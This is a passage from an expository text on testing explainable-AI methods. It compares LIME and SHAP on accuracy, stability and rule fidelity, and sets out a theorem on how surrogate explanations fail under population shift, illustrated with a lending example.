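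Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021) used a different standard in an earlier test, reported in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*. They generated strings from a grammar and labelled a string positive if it used one of the grammar's rules often enough. For example, 11000000 is positive because the pair 00 occurs three times, and the correct explanation is those six zeros. This is a sufficient set, like the certificates discussed earlier, rather than a division of credit. SHAP found such sets more accurately than LIME. Accuracy fell as the number of rules in the grammar grew. Yalcin and colleagues use that number as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity.

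The choice of method also matters on real data. LIME and SHAP ranked different features as the most important for 1,527 of 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in a standard dataset.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scores explanations by how well they predict the effect of perturbing the input, and LIME scored higher than SHAP. On California house prices, LIME's rank correlation was 0.711 and SHAP's was 0.626. On wine quality, both correlations were much lower, at 0.313 for LIME and 0.290 for SHAP.

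*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested explanations of models made of known rules, treating each explanation as a rule for predicting a positive outcome. LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 20%, 16% and 3% on three credit datasets. The rival explanations had no false positives, but they came from the models' own rules, which LIME could not see. The result is a good reason not to use LIME's output as a rule, but it doesn't show that another method without access to the models' rules would do better.

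Explanation methods can be compared on stability as well as accuracy. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a random forest fixed and rounded each person's age to one of 3, 5 or 10 values before passing it to the forest. SHAP's attributions changed more than LIME's in every condition, but LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the same explanation was rerun. The paper shows that for KernelSHAP, the rounding amounts to explaining the original forest for a person of a slightly different age, with ages in the baseline data rounded too. The changes in SHAP's attributions may therefore have been correct.

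### When the applicants change

A surrogate that passes a test on today's applicants may fail on next year's. Li proves a theorem about this. Suppose the surrogate's average loss is within $\varepsilon_0$ of the true model's, but there is a group $A$ for which its average loss is higher by at least $\delta$. Now replace a share $\lambda$ of the population with people from group $A$. The surrogate's average loss then exceeds the true model's by at least

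$$\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0.$$

If losses lie between 0 and $B$, the true model's own loss changes by at most $\lambda B$.

For example, suppose the lender's surrogate tree gives the wrong decision for everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and the right decision for everyone else. If the lender replaces a tenth of its applicants with people from that group, the theorem guarantees that the tree is wrong for at least 9% of the new mix, and the exact figure is 10.9%.

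Li concludes that every explanation simpler than the model fails some suitably chosen test. But the theorem assumes that a group like $A$ exists, and the gap theorem guarantees only one input on which the explanation is wrong, which may never occur in the population. For the lender who rejects one sequence of 1,000 answers, "approve everyone" fails Li's test only if a noticeable share of new applicants give exactly that sequence. A group that a real lender already serves in small numbers is a greater risk. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, a test on 1,000 random applicants would include only about ten of its members, so a lender that expects the group to grow should test it separately.
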